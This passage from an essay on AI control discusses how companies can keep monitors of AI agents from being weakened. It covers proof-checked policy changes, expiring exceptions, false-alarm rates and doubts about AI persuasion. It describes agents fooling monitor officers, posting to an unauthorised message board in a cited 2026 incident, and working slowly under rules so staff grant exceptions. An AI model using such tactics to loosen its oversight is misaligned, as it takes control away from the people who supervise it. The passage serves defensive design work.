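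The company can also restrict what the first group reads. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that shorter and slower messages are less persuasive, but an AI limited to human length and speed was still as persuasive as coached debaters. For a superintelligent AI, Babcock and colleagues list a stricter option, which is to let out only a few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order. That leaves almost no room for an argument, but it gives up most of the agent's usefulness, for the reasons given in the discussion of narrow rules.

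### Changes that must come with a proof

The monitor can refuse some changes to its policy, no matter who approves them. Designers could write a short list *C* of requests that must never run, such as reading a payroll file or writing to the monitor's own policy, and store it in memory that nobody can rewrite. The rest of the policy stays editable. The monitor accepts a new policy *P* only if it comes with a valid proof that *P* permits no request on *C*.

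The guarantee then holds through any series of proposed changes. The first policy permits nothing in *C*. If the current policy permits nothing in *C*, a proposed change without a valid proof leaves it in place, and one with a valid proof replaces it with another policy that permits nothing in *C*. By induction, no policy the monitor uses permits anything in *C*. The argument doesn't depend on what the officers do, so it holds even if the agent has fooled all five.

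This is the strongest of the four remedies because it requires trusting a proof checker instead of people. If an AI writes the proofs, the checker must also hold up if that AI tries to cheat. The people who maintain or override the monitor must not be able to replace its proof checker, or they could get around the restriction by installing a different monitor.

Nobody can correct a mistake in *C*, so the dilemma remains on a smaller scale. That is easier to accept for two or three rules than for a whole policy, and designers can leave out anything they might reasonably want to change. The list also identifies files by location, so it would not stop an employee from copying payroll data into the project folder. To prevent that, the company would need a similar restriction on its staff's computers.

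### Are people really so easy to move?

Some writers think the trials exaggerate what AI persuasion can do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI beats human experts in studies but finds no evidence of comparable effects outside them, even though political campaigns and intelligence agencies could use it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise argues that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves point out that an AI has to reach its audience, hold people's attention and compete with views they already have, and that few people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes debating policy with a chatbot.

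These are good reasons to doubt that AI will easily swing elections, but they apply less well to the staff who run a monitor. Their job is to read the agent's reports, so the agent already has their attention. It may need to convince only three people, about a technical matter that it knows better than they do and that they have no strong feelings about.

The better reason for optimism is that a company can choose the conditions under which people deal with the agent. Babcock and colleagues note that only a few people need to deal with a confined AI directly, so the company can screen and train them carefully, although they may face "extremely clever trickery". The company can also instruct an officer to refuse certain requests regardless of the argument, whereas voters have to make up their own minds. None of the trials gave participants such instructions, so the trials don't show how well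 people would follow them. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the larger phishing trial's researchers work, reports their advice to assume that personalised emails will eventually compromise some accounts and to limit the damage in advance. For a monitor, that means designing procedures that still work after the agent has fooled somebody.

### Loosening the monitor for convenience

People may also weaken a monitor because it interrupts their work, even if the agent hasn't persuaded them to. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may disable an alarm that seems to go off for no reason, and that a researcher who runs into the limits of a containment system may break something important to get around them.

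False alarms can make it look reasonable to approve blocked sessions without checking them. Tether, the monitor for coding agents described earlier, wrongly blocked 4.7% of harmless sessions. At that rate, a company running 1,000 harmless sessions a day would see 47 wrongly blocked each day, or 1,410 in a 30-day month. If Tether also blocked one real attack that month, an employee who approved every blocked session without looking would be right 1,410 times out of 1,411. The employee would save time, and colleagues would probably be pleased until someone discovered that the attack had been approved.

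Warnings do not help if nobody acts on them. In the OpenAI incident of 2026, an internal team saw an agent posting to an unauthorised message board in late May but did nothing about it, according to Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*

A capable agent could take advantage of this without writing anything misleading. It could work slowly whenever a rule was in its way and quickly when staff granted an exception, and staff would conclude that the rule was causing the delay. The company could test whether it was by giving the same task to people or to a weaker agent under the same restrictions.

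Exceptions should also expire. A company that grants one permanent exception a week has 52 after a year, and nobody is likely to remember the reason for most of them. If each exception lasts a week, only about one is open at a time, and staff have to decide again to keep it open. When staff keep renewing the same exception, the policy probably needs an amendment, which should go through the same approvals and proofs as any other change.
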